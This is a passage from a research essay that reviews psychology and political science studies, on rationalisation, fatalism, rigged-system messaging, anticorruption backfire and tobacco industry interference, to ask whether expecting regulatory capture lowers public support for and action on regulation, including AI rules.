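In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. The survey opened with a forecast from a panel of experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within a percentage point. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

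Republicans liked the idea of a Gore presidency more when the forecast had Gore winning, and liked the idea of a Bush presidency less when it had Bush losing. Democrats also cooled on Gore when he was behind. They warmed a little to Bush when he was ahead, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Kay and colleagues call cooling on a likely loser "sour grapes" and warming to a likely winner "sweet lemons". Independents and undecided voters, who presumably cared less about the result, showed neither effect.

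An election forecast also shows what other people want, which might itself sway someone, so the second study used a decision that students had no part in. In it, 203 Stanford students were told that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a rise (or a cut) in tuition fees, and that the change would be very large (or very small). The more likely a very large rise was, the less students minded it, and the less likely a very large cut was, the less they wanted it. The odds of a small change made no difference to their views. Whatever the odds, students still preferred a cut to a rise.

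Reactance theory in psychology predicts the opposite, that people want something more when they are told they can't have it. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that people can react in either way, depending on whether the matter is settled. The researchers told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

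Compared with the students who read nothing further, those who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more, and those who thought it was only probable liked them less. The two effects were about equal in size among students who drove often (standardised coefficients of +0.41 and −0.40), and neither effect appeared among students who rarely drove.

The second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. Participants who read that the US government would definitely impose the ban cared less about using a phone while driving than those who hadn't heard about a ban. Those who read that officials might still vote it down cared more, even when the text called the chance of this "quite small". These differences disappeared when the ban was in India. Participants therefore probably weren't just taking certainty as a sign that the ban was a good idea, since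 a certain ban in India would have suggested the same thing.

One plausible reason that "very likely" and "certain" have opposite effects is that people can still stop a restriction that is only very likely. Their attachment to what it would take away keeps them fighting, and they might win. Once the restriction can't be stopped, the attachment only hurts. But this doesn't fit easily with the tuition study, in which odds of 80% were enough to make students mind a rise less. Part of the difference may be that the studies compared different groups. The tuition study had no group that heard nothing about fees, so it shows that students minded a probable rise less than an improbable one, but it can't show whether hearing about a rise had put them all on the defensive. An election is also a different kind of event from a ban, which takes away something people already do.

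Laurin later looked for the same reaction outside the laboratory in three field studies, one of them preregistered. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, San Franciscans rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles, Ontarians a smoking ban, and Americans Donald Trump's presidency, more in the days just after each took effect than in the days just before. These studies add some support, but the original experiments are weaker evidence than their neat results suggest. The speed limit study had about 25 people in each group, several of the important results are close to the significance threshold, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either paper. Kay and colleagues also derived their prediction partly from cognitive dissonance theory, and a multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce a classic dissonance experiment did not find the expected effect. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers,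 van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses what to conclude from that attempt.

If the effects are real, their influence on demand for regulation would depend on what people think is inevitable. Someone sure that companies will get a weak version of a rule may come to think it isn't so bad. That raises *K*, the value of a captured rule in the support model, and makes them readier to accept it. Someone sure that no rule will pass may decide that the rule was never worth having. In the model, a person who merely expects a bill to fail has no reason to oppose it, but sour grapes would give them one. In both cases the person also loses the anger that might have made them act without hope of winning.

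A warning that capture is very likely, but that people can still prevent it, might instead make them want a sound rule more. This is a stretch, because reactance theory is about freedoms and capture takes away a protection. People with little at stake also hardly reacted in any of these experiments, and most people have less at stake in the design of a regulatory agency than a daily driver has in the speed limit.

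### Doubting that a rule will work

Climate policy is where researchers have most often asked whether people think a rule would work. One meta-analysis pooled 89 datasets on public opinion about climate taxes and laws, covering 119,465 people in 33 countries. Of the 15 factors it examined, perceived fairness (r = 0.65) and perceived effectiveness (0.54) had the strongest correlations with support. The correlation was weaker for concern about climate change (0.48) and much weaker for trust (0.23), political ideology (−0.18) and knowledge of the subject (0.14). For regulations alone, excluding taxes and other economic measures, the correlations were higher, at 0.78 for fairness and 0.73 for effectiveness.

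Whether people think a rule will work predicts their support for it much better than whether they trust institutions. If expecting capture makes a rule seem ineffective, it could greatly reduce support. But people who dislike fuel taxes for other reasons will readily agree that the taxes don't work, so the correlation may overstate this effect.

Questions about effectiveness also don't distinguish between believing a rule does nothing and believing it does harm, as the support model does. A fuel tax that leaves emissions unchanged still takes money from drivers, so it is worse than no tax. An emissions limit that companies evade costs the public much less. Doubts about effectiveness should therefore reduce support for taxes more than support for regulations, but the meta-analysis found the reverse. The comparison was exploratory and could reflect which countries and policies were in each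 group, but it is some evidence against the model. Perhaps people don't put much value on a rule that would do a little good.

Trust in the institutions that carry out policy, such as courts and the civil service, correlated more strongly with support (r = 0.43) than trust in politicians and parties did (r = 0.21). Regulatory capture can affect both groups, but a captured agency belongs to the first. When people judged a policy's fairness, they mostly considered how it treats different groups (r = 0.73) and gave much less weight to whether it was fair to them personally (r = 0.17). People who think a law lets powerful companies off lightly may therefore object to it even if they would lose no money by it.

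### Believing it is too late

Climate fatalism, the belief that nothing can stop climate change, is more extreme than capture fatalism. If warming is unstoppable, even a perfect law can't achieve its main purpose, so *B*, the value of a sound rule, falls along with *K*. A capture fatalist still thinks a sound rule would be worth having. So if climate fatalism barely reduces support for climate laws, belief in capture should reduce it even less, at least where people expect a captured rule to be weak rather than harmful.

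In two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address it. This fatalism also changed the link between seeing climate change as dangerous and responding to it. But willingness to pay is a demanding test of support, closer to the spending questions in trust research than to questions about limiting companies. People who didn't want to pay may also have found it comforting to believe that paying was pointless.

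An American experiment with 1,760 people tested whether fatalistic language changed support for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which set aside $369 billion for climate measures. The fatalistic passage described warming as faster than feared and likely to outpace people's ability to adapt, and described a mass extinction as already under way. The researchers reported that it reduced support for the law only among Independents. Crediting the law to President Biden and leading Democrats in a separate version lowered support among both Republicans and Independents.

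That passage is bleak about the planet but contains no claim that laws can't help. The same is true of much "doom" messaging, which may frighten people without making them fatalistic. Fear and fatalism may have opposite effects on support for policy. In a British survey of 418 people, those who felt more fear supported climate policy more, and those who felt more dread supported it less.

A study in *Science Advances* compared doom messages with other kinds of climate communication. The researchers reported in Scientific American that doom messages were very good at getting people to share climate information online, but had no effect on support for climate policy. In Resilience, they added that people who received these messages were significantly less likely than a neutral control group to take action that required effort. Active demand therefore fell while stated support did not, though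 the action was effort on behalf of the environment, not political campaigning.

Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, surveyed 1,580 Americans about twelve arguments that accept climate change as real but justify doing little about it. The twelve include outright doom and the claim that serious change is impossible. But in their own summary for DeSmog, *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026), they single out three others for weakening support: that other countries should act first, that policy should rely on voluntary measures, and that climate policy is unjust to ordinary people. Only about a third of respondents agreed with the argument about other countries, but it had the strongest link with opposition.

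That argument is partly about futility, since American cuts achieve less if China keeps building coal plants, and partly about fairness, since Americans would make sacrifices that others avoid. The belief that regulation always ends up serving the industry also combines futility and unfairness. The Rhodes and Kulin results can't separate the effects of the two, but they suggest that people are less bothered by a rule's failure than by the idea that somebody else will profit from it.

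Committed fatalists also seem to be rarer than people think. In a 2025 survey of 1,431 Canadians, reported in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, only 11–12% described themselves as climate doomers, meaning they believed that climate action no longer matters. On average, respondents guessed that 42% of Canadians were doomers. If belief in capture follows a similar pattern, polls may show little effect of fatalism on support because few people are committed fatalists.

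Better tests are coming. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a large American experiment on beliefs about the long-term future, due to finish in January 2027. Another team designed an experiment for spring 2026 in which one group reads that human psychology makes inaction on climate inevitable, another reads about successful climate campaigns, and a third reads something unrelated. Everyone then answers questions about fatalism, collective efficacy, support for policy and intentions to act. The same design, with industry lobbying in place of human psychology, would be very close to the experiment needed to test whether expecting capture reduces support for AI regulation.

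### When a rule seems to favour big companies

In an experiment reported in *Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action*, Menon, Nissen and Osgood (2025) told people that regulation would be easier on big business than on everyone else. They noted that Americans mostly dislike large corporations and like small businesses, so a rule that is easy for large companies to absorb but hard for small ones might seem wrong to people, whatever it does for the climate.

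They first surveyed 2,000 Americans in February 2023, asking which companies would find it easiest to comply with climate rules. The most common answer was companies with low emissions (29%), while 21% chose large companies. People who chose large companies supported climate regulation less than those who chose low emitters, even after adjusting for party and ideology.

The experiment used a different sample of 2,000. One group of 800 read that new rules would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies, some of which might shut down, and would do less harm to large ones. A second group of 800 read almost the same text, but with heavy emitters as the companies that would suffer and low emitters as the ones that would cope. The remaining 400 read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for new regulations on businesses' emissions on a seven-point scale.

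People who read that small companies would suffer were less supportive than either of the other groups. Those who read about heavy emitters were almost as supportive as those who read nothing, probably because most people already assumed that polluters would bear the cost. The table shows how much less supportive the small-company group was than the heavy-emitter group, broken down by how respondents had rated corporate America and the oil and gas industry before the experiment.

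| Respondents' view beforehand | Effect on support (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|
| More negative about big corporations | −0.57 |
| More positive about big corporations | −0.31 |
| More negative about oil and gas companies | −0.74 |
| More positive about oil and gas companies | −0.17 |

Menon and colleagues split respondents at the midpoint of each rating, so the average effect must be a little under half a point. That is a large effect for a few sentences of text, especially since experiments that lower people's trust in government usually leave their policy views almost unchanged. The question about support came on the same page as the text, so the effect may not last. The difference between people who liked and disliked oil companies was statistically significant, but the difference between people who liked and disliked big corporations was significant only after adjusting for respondents'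 other characteristics.

The evidence favours a moral explanation for the drop in support over a judgement about results. Neither text suggested that the rules would fail, and both told readers that the rules might slow climate change, so doubts about effectiveness are unlikely to explain the drop. Menon and colleagues found that the text about small companies raised agreement that regulation may harm businesses that have done nothing wrong by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It raised agreement that regulation could endanger "the jobs of people like me" by the same amount, so self-interest may have played a part too. But people who worked for small companies, who had the most to fear, didn't react measurably more strongly than people who worked for large ones. However, fairness and job worries together seem to account for only around a fifth of the effect on support for regulation, and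 the researchers are cautious even about that estimate.

People with low confidence in companies usually want more regulation. Here, dislike of big corporations seems to have made people turn more sharply against it, because they had just read that the corporations would benefit. Anger at an industry can therefore raise or lower demand for regulation, depending on whether people think it would burden that industry or help it.

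In the support model, the text about small companies describes a harmful rule. Suppose someone puts the chance of capture at one half and values a captured rule at 10, a little better than no rule. With *B* = 100 and *C* = 10 as before, regulation is worth a net 45 to them. If they then decide that a captured rule would drive small firms out of business and lower its value to −80, the net value drops to zero and their support ends, even though their estimate of the chance of capture hasn't changed.

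The experiment never mentioned lobbying, and people can think large companies cope better with rules simply because they have more lawyers. Still, its text closely resembles Stigler's kind of capture. An argument that licensing AI developers would protect the largest companies from start-ups has the same structure. Nobody has run the matching experiment for the other kind of capture, in which companies get the rules loosened for everyone. The model predicts a smaller drop in support in that case, since a loose rule leaves no small firm worse off than having no rule. Readers who resent big companies might well respond by asking for a stricter rule.

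## Does talk of a rigged system stop people from acting?

Doom messages about the climate did not change support for climate policy, but they made people less likely to do anything that took effort. Campaigners against the influence of money in politics spread a similar message, that the rich have bought the system and ordinary voters no longer count. If such messages have the same effect, telling people that companies control their regulators could leave demand for regulation high in polls while fewer people act on it. The closest test so far used adverts for voter registration.

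### Four adverts

Levine and Stiles (2016) ran the experiment in *Does rhetoric about political inequality reduce citizen engagement?* with Long Distance Voter, a non-profit whose website helps Americans register to vote. The organisation had a grant of free advertising on Google. Whenever someone searched for one of 3,168 phrases, such as "how to register", Google auctioned the advertising space. If the organisation won, one of two adverts appeared at random.

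The adverts differed in a single line. The control advert had the line that had worked best for the organisation until then, "Registering is quick, easy, & free", and the other had a line about political influence. Levine and Stiles tested four such lines in early June 2016, during the presidential primaries, in separate experiments of 9 to 12 hours each.

| Line in the advert | Share who clicked | Share who clicked the control advert | Relative change |
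|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy Buying Elections | 3.9% | 7.3% | −46.7% |
| The System is Rigged | 4.5% | 8.1% | −43.6% |
| Your Voice is Not Yet Being Heard | 10.8% | 13.6% | −20.7% |
| Be Heard this Election | 7.7% | 8.2% | −5.8% (not distinguishable from zero) |

Each advert appeared thousands of times, so chance can't explain the first three results. In two further experiments, the researchers added "Join millions who agree" to the adverts about the wealthy and the rigged system. Both still drew fewer clicks than the control, though the gap was smaller.

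These people were already looking for a way to register, which makes them hard to discourage. But clicks are a limited measure. Somebody who ignored the advert may have gone to an official website lower down the page, and Google doesn't share that information. A line about the wealthy under the heading "Free Voter Registration" may also have looked like a partisan stunt, which would put off people who only wanted a form without making them feel less able to influence politics.

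The control advert is another problem, because it promised that registering would be easy. Replacing that promise with any other line removed a reason to click, whatever the new line said about the system. But "Be Heard this Election" also replaced it and did about as well as the control, so losing the promise probably doesn't explain why clicks nearly halved for the two bleakest lines.

### Keener on reform, less sure of voting

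To find out whether the harm went beyond responses to the advert itself, Levine and Stiles surveyed 515 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents imagined they had moved to a new state and were searching for how to register to vote, and each saw one of the five adverts. They rated how likely they were to click on it, how likely they were to vote in November, and how much priority the federal government should give to new limits on campaign spending. The table gives the difference from the control group, with all answers converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

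| Line in the advert | Would click (control: 0.43) | Would vote (control: 0.85) | Priority for spending limits (control: 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy Buying Elections | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| The System is Rigged | −0.22 | −0.07 (p = 0.09) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Your Voice is Not Yet Being Heard | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Be Heard this Election | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |

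"Wealthy Buying Elections" made people want campaign finance reform more but made them less sure that they would vote. We would expect this pattern if believing in capture reduces active demand but doesn't change stated support, or even increases it.

The evidence for it is weak, however. The effect on voting has a p-value of 0.05 and the effect on reform a p-value of 0.03. Four messages and three questions gave twelve chances to find an effect, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four messages. It is more reassuring that all three lines about unequal influence lowered voting intentions by similar amounts, while "Be Heard this Election" didn't. The respondents were younger and more liberal than the country, as people on Mechanical Turk tend to be, and they were predicting what they would do five months later. One line in an imaginary advert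 seems very unlikely to keep anybody from voting in November. It more likely dampened respondents' mood only while they answered.

The result on reform also does not carry over neatly to AI safety rules. Limits on campaign spending address the problem that the advert named, and the equivalent for AI is a rule against lobbying. People who hear that companies write the safety rules might want stricter lobbying rules and still think the safety rules are pointless.

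The paper circulated as a working paper dated June 2016. Levine's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), which lists journal articles up to March 2025, includes no published version.

### Why an appeal might undermine itself

In *American Insecurity* (2015), Levine argued that rhetoric about people's money troubles is "self-undermining" because it reminds them that they are short of time and money just as they are being asked to give one or the other to a cause. They come away agreeing that the problem is serious but do nothing about it.

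Levine summarised the experiments behind this in a New York Times article, *Don't talk about those unpaid bills* (2015). Among people who faced or might face financial insecurity, those who read or heard an appeal about it were 24% to 45% less likely to donate than those who received only basic information, and they gave 20% to 58% less on average. Appeals unrelated to household finances caused no such drop. On the website of ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, Levine adds that people usually decide on the spot when asked for money or time, so whatever the appeal has just brought to mind can sway the decision.

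Talk of a rigged system would have to work differently, since it doesn't remind people of unpaid bills. Levine and Stiles think it lowers external efficacy by reminding people that officials don't listen to them. Under the action model set out earlier, this reduces a person's perceived chance of changing anything. But Levine and Stiles didn't ask respondents how much influence they felt they had, so the explanation is a guess.

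Haenschen, Collier and Tedesco (2024) offer some support for it in *The normatively troubling impact of attitudes toward the role of money*. In three American surveys with 2,789 respondents in all, people who disliked the role of money in politics thought the government was less responsive to them. Republicans and Democrats didn't differ in this. The link could run the other way, since people who feel ignored may look for something to blame. Attitudes towards corporations had no such link, so thinking badly of companies doesn't seem to make people feel powerless.

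### Flyers about corrupt mayors

*Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (Chong, De La O and colleagues, 2015) reports a field experiment in Mexico that measured votes. The experiment used federal audits of how mayors in twelve municipalities had spent a fund for local infrastructure. A week before the 2009 municipal elections, distributors delivered flyers to homes in 450 of the 2,360 voting precincts. In 150 of these precincts, the flyer gave the share of the fund that the mayor had spent corruptly, for example through fake receipts or inflated invoices. In the other 300, the flyer looked the same but reported only how much of the fund the mayor had spent or how much had gone to poor areas.

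Turnout was 52% in the precincts with the harmless flyers and 1.3 percentage points lower where the flyer exposed corruption. The mayor's party lost votes equal to 0.43% of registered voters. The challengers lost twice as much, 0.86%, although the flyer didn't accuse them of anything. Chong and colleagues suspect that voters concluded that no politician could be trusted to stay out of corruption. The challengers lost the most votes where they had nominated local congressmen, who hold one of the least respected jobs in Mexican politics. This comes close to fatalism, because these voters seem to have treated a mayor's corruption as evidence that any replacement would be corrupt too.

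Where the flyer reported that more than 66% of the money had been spent corruptly, turnout fell by 7 points, but that figure comes from only two of the twelve municipalities. Oddly, flyers reporting less than 33% cut turnout by 1.8 points, while those reporting between 33% and 66% had no detectable effect. In a survey of 750 voters about ten days after the election, the flyers had changed people's opinion of the local government's honesty only where corruption was worst. So some people seem to have stayed home without learning anything new. The flyer may have worked as a reminder, as Levine's appeals did, although a survey this size could easily miss a modest change of opinion.

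Two features of Mexican elections at the time made giving up more reasonable than it might be elsewhere. Mayors couldn't run for re-election, so voters couldn't punish the one responsible directly. The law also barred parties from campaigning in the last week before the vote, so no challenger could respond to the flyer by promising to clean things up.

Chong and colleagues review earlier research on corruption and turnout, which found mixed results. Corruption scandals had no effect on turnout in the United States. In post-communist countries, people who saw more corruption were slightly more likely to vote. In Brazil, where voting is compulsory, exposing a left-wing candidate's criminal record lowered turnout, but exposing a centre-right candidate's had no effect.

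### Expecting everyone else to go along

Believing that corruption is everywhere can also draw people into it. A driver who thinks most police officers take bribes sees little risk in offering one, and an officer who thinks most drivers will pay sees little risk in asking. If both act on these beliefs, the beliefs come true. *Corruption as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Corbacho, Gingerich and colleagues, 2016) tested this in Costa Rica with 4,200 face-to-face interviews. Some respondents saw a flyer reporting that the share of Costa Ricans who had witnessed corruption rose from 16% in 2006 to 24% in 2011. Others saw a flyer about how few people go to prison for armed assault, and a control group saw no flyer.

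People don't readily admit to bribery, so the interviewers also asked about it indirectly. They read out two statements, one about being willing to bribe an officer to avoid a traffic ticket and one about whether the respondent's mother was born between October and December. Respondents said only whether exactly one of the statements was true. That answer doesn't reveal whether a particular person would pay a bribe, but because researchers know what share of mothers were born in those months, they can estimate the share of a group who would. Combining this with a direct question, they estimated that 35% of those who saw the corruption flyer would bribe the officer, against 27% of the control group and 24% of those who read about the courts. On the direct question alone, the figures were 20% and 17%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

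In *The Curse of Good Intentions*, Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021) used real money instead of a hypothetical bribe. In Lagos, Nigeria, 1,200 people played a game in which they and a stranger each had $5. A player could pay a $1.50 bribe to take the stranger's $5, ending up with $8.50. The researchers explained afterwards that there was no stranger. Before playing, most players read one of five messages about corruption.

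In the control group, 41% paid the bribe. A message that corruption was widespread raised the chance of paying by 13 percentage points. Even a message about religious leaders condemning corruption raised it by 10 points. The other three messages, about the state government's successes, local efforts and corruption as theft of people's taxes, had no statistically significant effect on average.

Cheeseman and Peiffer traced the harm to "pessimistic perceivers", people who already thought corruption was pervasive. For them, four of the five messages made bribery more likely, by 12 to 20 points. If this is right, warnings about capture would do the most damage among people who are already close to fatalism. Bergeron-Boutin, Ciobanu and colleagues (2023), in *Replicating Backfire Effects in Anti-Corruption Messaging*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the average effects, but found the result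 for pessimists fragile. Nearly everyone in the sample thought corruption was common, and the results shifted with the cut-off between pessimists and others. The survey also measured pessimism after people had read the messages, which can bias such comparisons.

Other studies of the same backfire effect have had mixed results. *Unraveling the Paradox of Anticorruption Messaging* found it in a survey experiment in Honduras. *Can Norm-Based Information Campaigns Reduce Corruption?* (Erlich and Gans-Morse, 2023) found no sign of it in three preregistered experiments in Ukraine between 2017 and 2021, even among the people expected to be most susceptible. Appeals to fight corruption had small, short-lived benefits. Messages that also said corruption was declining had larger, longer-lasting benefits, but only among the limited group who believed that claim.

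Paying a bribe is very different from giving up on politics. A study in Jakarta, which Cheeseman and Peiffer describe, measured something closer to giving up. Peiffer gave about 1,000 households one of four messages on corruption or the fight against it. All four reduced people's confidence that ordinary citizens can easily join that fight and made them less willing to join an anticorruption organisation or a protest, even though one message was written to mobilise people. Willingness to report corruption barely changed. These results fit a loss of collective efficacy, because a protest needs other people to turn out, while reporting needs only an official who will follow it up.

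### Bad news that got people to sign

In India, news of wrongdoing had the opposite effect. For *Activating Change* (2024), Afridi, Basistha and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Indian men in May and June 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals were overcharging for beds, and 62% of respondents said they had paid a bribe for medical care. At the end of the survey, respondents could support a group campaigning for better government regulation of health care. Some could sign a petition to the health minister, some could donate part of their survey earnings, some could watch a video on how to help, and the rest could choose among the three.

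One group first watched a three-minute video about fraud in the health sector. Another was told that 90% of earlier respondents were willing to protest, whereas people had guessed about 64% on average. A third group received both treatments. Among people who received neither, 26% signed the petition with their full name. The fraud video raised that share by 11 percentage points, the correction about other people by 14, and the two together by 15.6. Neither treatment made people more likely to donate or to watch the video on how to help.

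Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring demand for regulation, because the signers were asking a government to control an industry. The fraud video was about what hospitals did to patients, while "Wealthy Buying Elections" was about who controls the government, which voters and petitioners have to rely on. That difference may explain why the video got people to act and "Wealthy Buying Elections" discouraged them, though the studies also differ in country, year and cause. If so, a story about an AI company hiding a dangerous fault should raise active demand, and a story about the same company writing its own safety law could lower it. The benefit may also be limited to easy actions, since signing takes seconds and donating costs money.

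### Distrust with and without efficacy

William Gamson, whose idea Shingles drew on, proposed in *Power and Discontent* (1968) that people are easiest to mobilise when they have little trust in the authorities and a strong sense of political efficacy. Either one alone should leave them passive.

An early test supported Gamson's prediction that distrust would make people who feel politically effective more active. The sociologist Jeffery Paige studied Black men in Newark, New Jersey, after the 1967 riot and found that those who had taken part tended to distrust the government and to know a lot about politics, which he used as a measure of efficacy. Later surveys of more ordinary participation, such as voting and contacting officials, have had mixed results. People who feel effective are usually more active whether or not they trust the government, but distrust often does not make them even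 more active.

The experiments in India allow a rough test of the hypothesis, which predicts that people who learn both that hospitals are cheating them and that most others would protest should be much more willing to act than people who learn only one of these things. Those who learned both were hardly more willing than those who learned only that others would protest. But most respondents had already experienced fraud personally, so the information may have added little distrust, and distrust of hospitals isn't the same as distrust of the authorities. On this evidence, people are more likely to lack efficacy than distrust, the other of Gamson's two ingredients.

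People can also feel able to influence one target but not another. Valdes, in *Examining the Effects of Priming on Private Politics Use*, had American students choose between two petitions against the overfishing of bluefin tuna, one addressed to a government agency and one to the oil company BP. The agency was chosen by 81% of students who had read nothing about earlier campaigns, 93% of those who had read about a campaign that influenced the agency, and 53% of those who had read about one that influenced companies. Everyone had to sign one petition, so the experiment doesn't show who would have signed neither. The results suggest that some people who give up on a captured regulator might turn to boycotts or pressure on the firms. In a survey about regulation, they would be counted as lost support even though they hadn't become passive.

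Chopra, Maréchal and Roth (2018) registered an experiment, *Beliefs about State Capture and Political Disengagement*, on how beliefs about lobbying affect political disengagement. They planned to recruit 2,000 people, half of them in a control group, and to finish on 5 November 2018. The public entry doesn't describe what either group would read, so it is unclear whether the design could have separated a belief that lobbyists are powerful from a belief that nobody can stop them. The entry, which dates from before the planned end of the experiment, gives the trial's status as "in development" and lists no results, data or paper.

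## Did knowing about tobacco industry influence weaken support for tobacco control?

The experiments on talk of a rigged system exposed people to a few words or a few minutes of bad news, whereas the public has had decades to learn that the tobacco industry lies and lobbies against regulation. In a 1988 survey in Western Australia, 75% of respondents found tobacco industry representatives "not at all believable", compared with 69% for used car salesmen. *Public attitudes to the tobacco industry* (Freeman, Hanley-Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports similar distrust in later surveys alongside strong support for regulation. In 2022–23, for example, 81% of Australians wanted a ban on tobacco advertising on social media, and about two-thirds wanted higher tobacco taxes to pay for treatment and health education.

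So people can distrust an industry and still support regulating it for a long time. But support might have been even higher if they had thought better of the companies or been more optimistic about beating them. Researchers have studied this by comparing people who hold different beliefs and by changing those beliefs in experiments.

### How the companies held off regulation

In all 50 states, American tobacco companies fought bills to restrict smoking at work, raise cigarette taxes and limit marketing. Matheny, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *The RICO Verdict and Corrective Statements*, describe how the companies gave money to politicians' campaigns, hired lobbyists, worked through front groups and stirred up controversy over established facts. When they couldn't defeat a bill, they tried to delay or weaken it.

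Tobacco companies also promoted pre-emption, in which a state law bars cities and counties from passing stricter rules. A town council that wants smoke-free restaurants may then have no power to require them. Many states adopted such clauses, and most were still in force when Matheny and colleagues wrote. Pre-emption suited the companies because their lobbyists found local politicians the hardest to influence.

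In 2006, a US federal court found that Philip Morris USA, R.J. Reynolds and other companies had violated racketeering laws by conspiring to mislead the public about smoking. The court listed 145 acts of racketeering and concluded that the companies would probably go on committing fraud. It ordered them to publish "corrective statements" about the dangers of smoking, but appeals delayed the first statements until November 2017.

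Tobacco regulation still advanced. Since 2007, 155 countries have adopted at least one of the six measures that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends, which include smoke-free laws, health warnings and higher taxes, according to PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025). Most countries have also joined the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), a WHO treaty. In 2025, 90% of the 129 members that reported on their progress said they had a comprehensive set of tobacco laws, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025).

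Tobacco control can also be reversed. New Zealand had some of the world's strictest tobacco laws until a new government repealed them. The *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025), which ranks 100 countries by how well they resist the industry, places New Zealand 53rd, down from 2nd in 2023. In the New Zealand part of the index, the country's Cancer Society accuses the government of using industry arguments to justify the repeal. The minister Casey Costello, quoted in Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index*, replied that the industry had no involvement in the government's smoke-free policies.

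### A treaty article against capture

The tobacco treaty comes very close to a legal ban on capture. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry" (quoted in Dela Rosa, 2025, *Integrating Tobacco Industry Monitoring into National Tobacco Control Monitoring*). Under guidelines adopted in 2008, officials should meet the companies only when regulation strictly requires it and should disclose any meetings they hold.

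Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, checked how far 155 countries had followed 24 of the 34 recommendations by January 2015. On average, countries had carried out 16% of these, mostly through general rules on conflicts of interest or party funding that were unrelated to the treaty. The figure counts partial steps as full ones, but it may miss undocumented informal practices.

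New measures usually covered only the health ministry, which left companies free to approach trade or finance ministries. In August 2026, the European Union's ombudsman opened an inquiry into such meetings. The Examination's *Top EU watchdog to investigate tobacco industry's undisclosed meetings with EU staff* (2026) describes at least six undisclosed meetings between Philip Morris International and European Commission staff from 2022 to 2024. The company sought help against tobacco rules and taxes in countries outside the EU. The Commission maintains that it strictly follows the treaty.

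In New Zealand, even politicians who worked on tobacco policy knew little about Article 5.3, and one admitted not knowing about it. Melissa-Jade Gregan, a co-author of the study that found this, said the country had largely limited itself to one of the 34 measures, a register of meetings with the industry at two government bodies (Almeida 2026, *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying*).

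Progress elsewhere is patchy. In the 2025 treaty reports, 44% of countries said they had measures to limit unnecessary contact with the industry, but only a quarter reported significant recent progress on the article. According to the GGTC's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), scores worsened in 46 countries and improved in 34, and only nine countries had written the article into their tobacco laws. (GGTC is a campaigning research centre in Thailand, and it counts any friendly contact with the industry against a government.)

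Strict tobacco laws therefore spread to most of the world even though most defences against industry influence were not in place. The delays and reversals show that this influence matters, but anyone who expected in 1990 that the companies would defeat every serious rule would have been wrong in most countries.

### Distrust of the industry goes with support for strict rules

*Tobacco Denormalization and Industry Beliefs Among Smokers from Four Countries* (Hammond, Fong and colleagues, 2006) reports that more than three-quarters of 9,058 smokers surveyed in Canada, the United States, the UK and Australia said that tobacco companies could not be trusted to tell the truth. *Adolescent Support for Tobacco Control Policies and Associations with Tobacco Denormalization Beliefs* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) summarises another analysis of the same survey project, in which smokers who thought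 the industry should take responsibility for the harm it causes were more likely to support regulating it. This is unsurprising, because wanting a company to take responsibility is close to wanting rules for it.

Public health researchers call efforts to spread such beliefs industry denormalisation. These efforts present the industry's conduct as unacceptable so that politicians and the public stop treating tobacco companies like any other business.

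The most relevant survey is Yao, Cheung and colleagues' *Association between tobacco industry denormalisation beliefs and support for tobacco endgame policies*, which asked 2,810 adults in Hong Kong in 2018 and 2019 whether they agreed with seven criticisms of tobacco manufacturers. One was that manufacturers interfere with tobacco control policies. Others were that they hide the harm of smoking and lure people into it. About three-quarters of respondents supported a total ban on tobacco sales, and they were about 6% more likely to support it for each additional criticism they agreed with. The link was stronger among smokers.

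If knowing about interference made people give up on rules, we would expect the opposite. But Yao and colleagues added the seven beliefs together, so we can't separate the effect of the belief about interference from the effects of the other six, which mostly concern how badly the companies treat the public. In the support model, beliefs like these raise *B*, the value of a sound rule, without changing the chance of capture.

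Chen and colleagues surveyed 13,964 Hong Kong secondary school students about 14 possible policies. Among students who did not smoke, those who thought worse of the industry were more likely to support each policy. Among the 748 who smoked, the link was clear for only two or three policies, partly because there were so few smokers. The questions about the industry covered whether it is respectable and whether it tries to get young people to smoke, but not lobbying.

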